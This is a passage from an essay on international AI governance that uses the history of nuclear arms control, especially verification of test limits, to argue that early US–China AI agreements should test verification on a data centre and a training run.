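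The nuclear record supports this only partly. After the agreements of 1963, the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled before it began to fall in the late 1980s. The early agreements made the rivalry less dangerous but hardly slowed it. That was bearable because people still had to decide to use the weapons. If the danger in AI comes from the capabilities themselves, steps that do not slow development may not leave enough time for later ones.

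Early steps can be more useful if they test verification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site with their own instruments, and the two governments then agreed on stricter checks. China and the United States could try something similar with one data centre each and a training run that both already know about.
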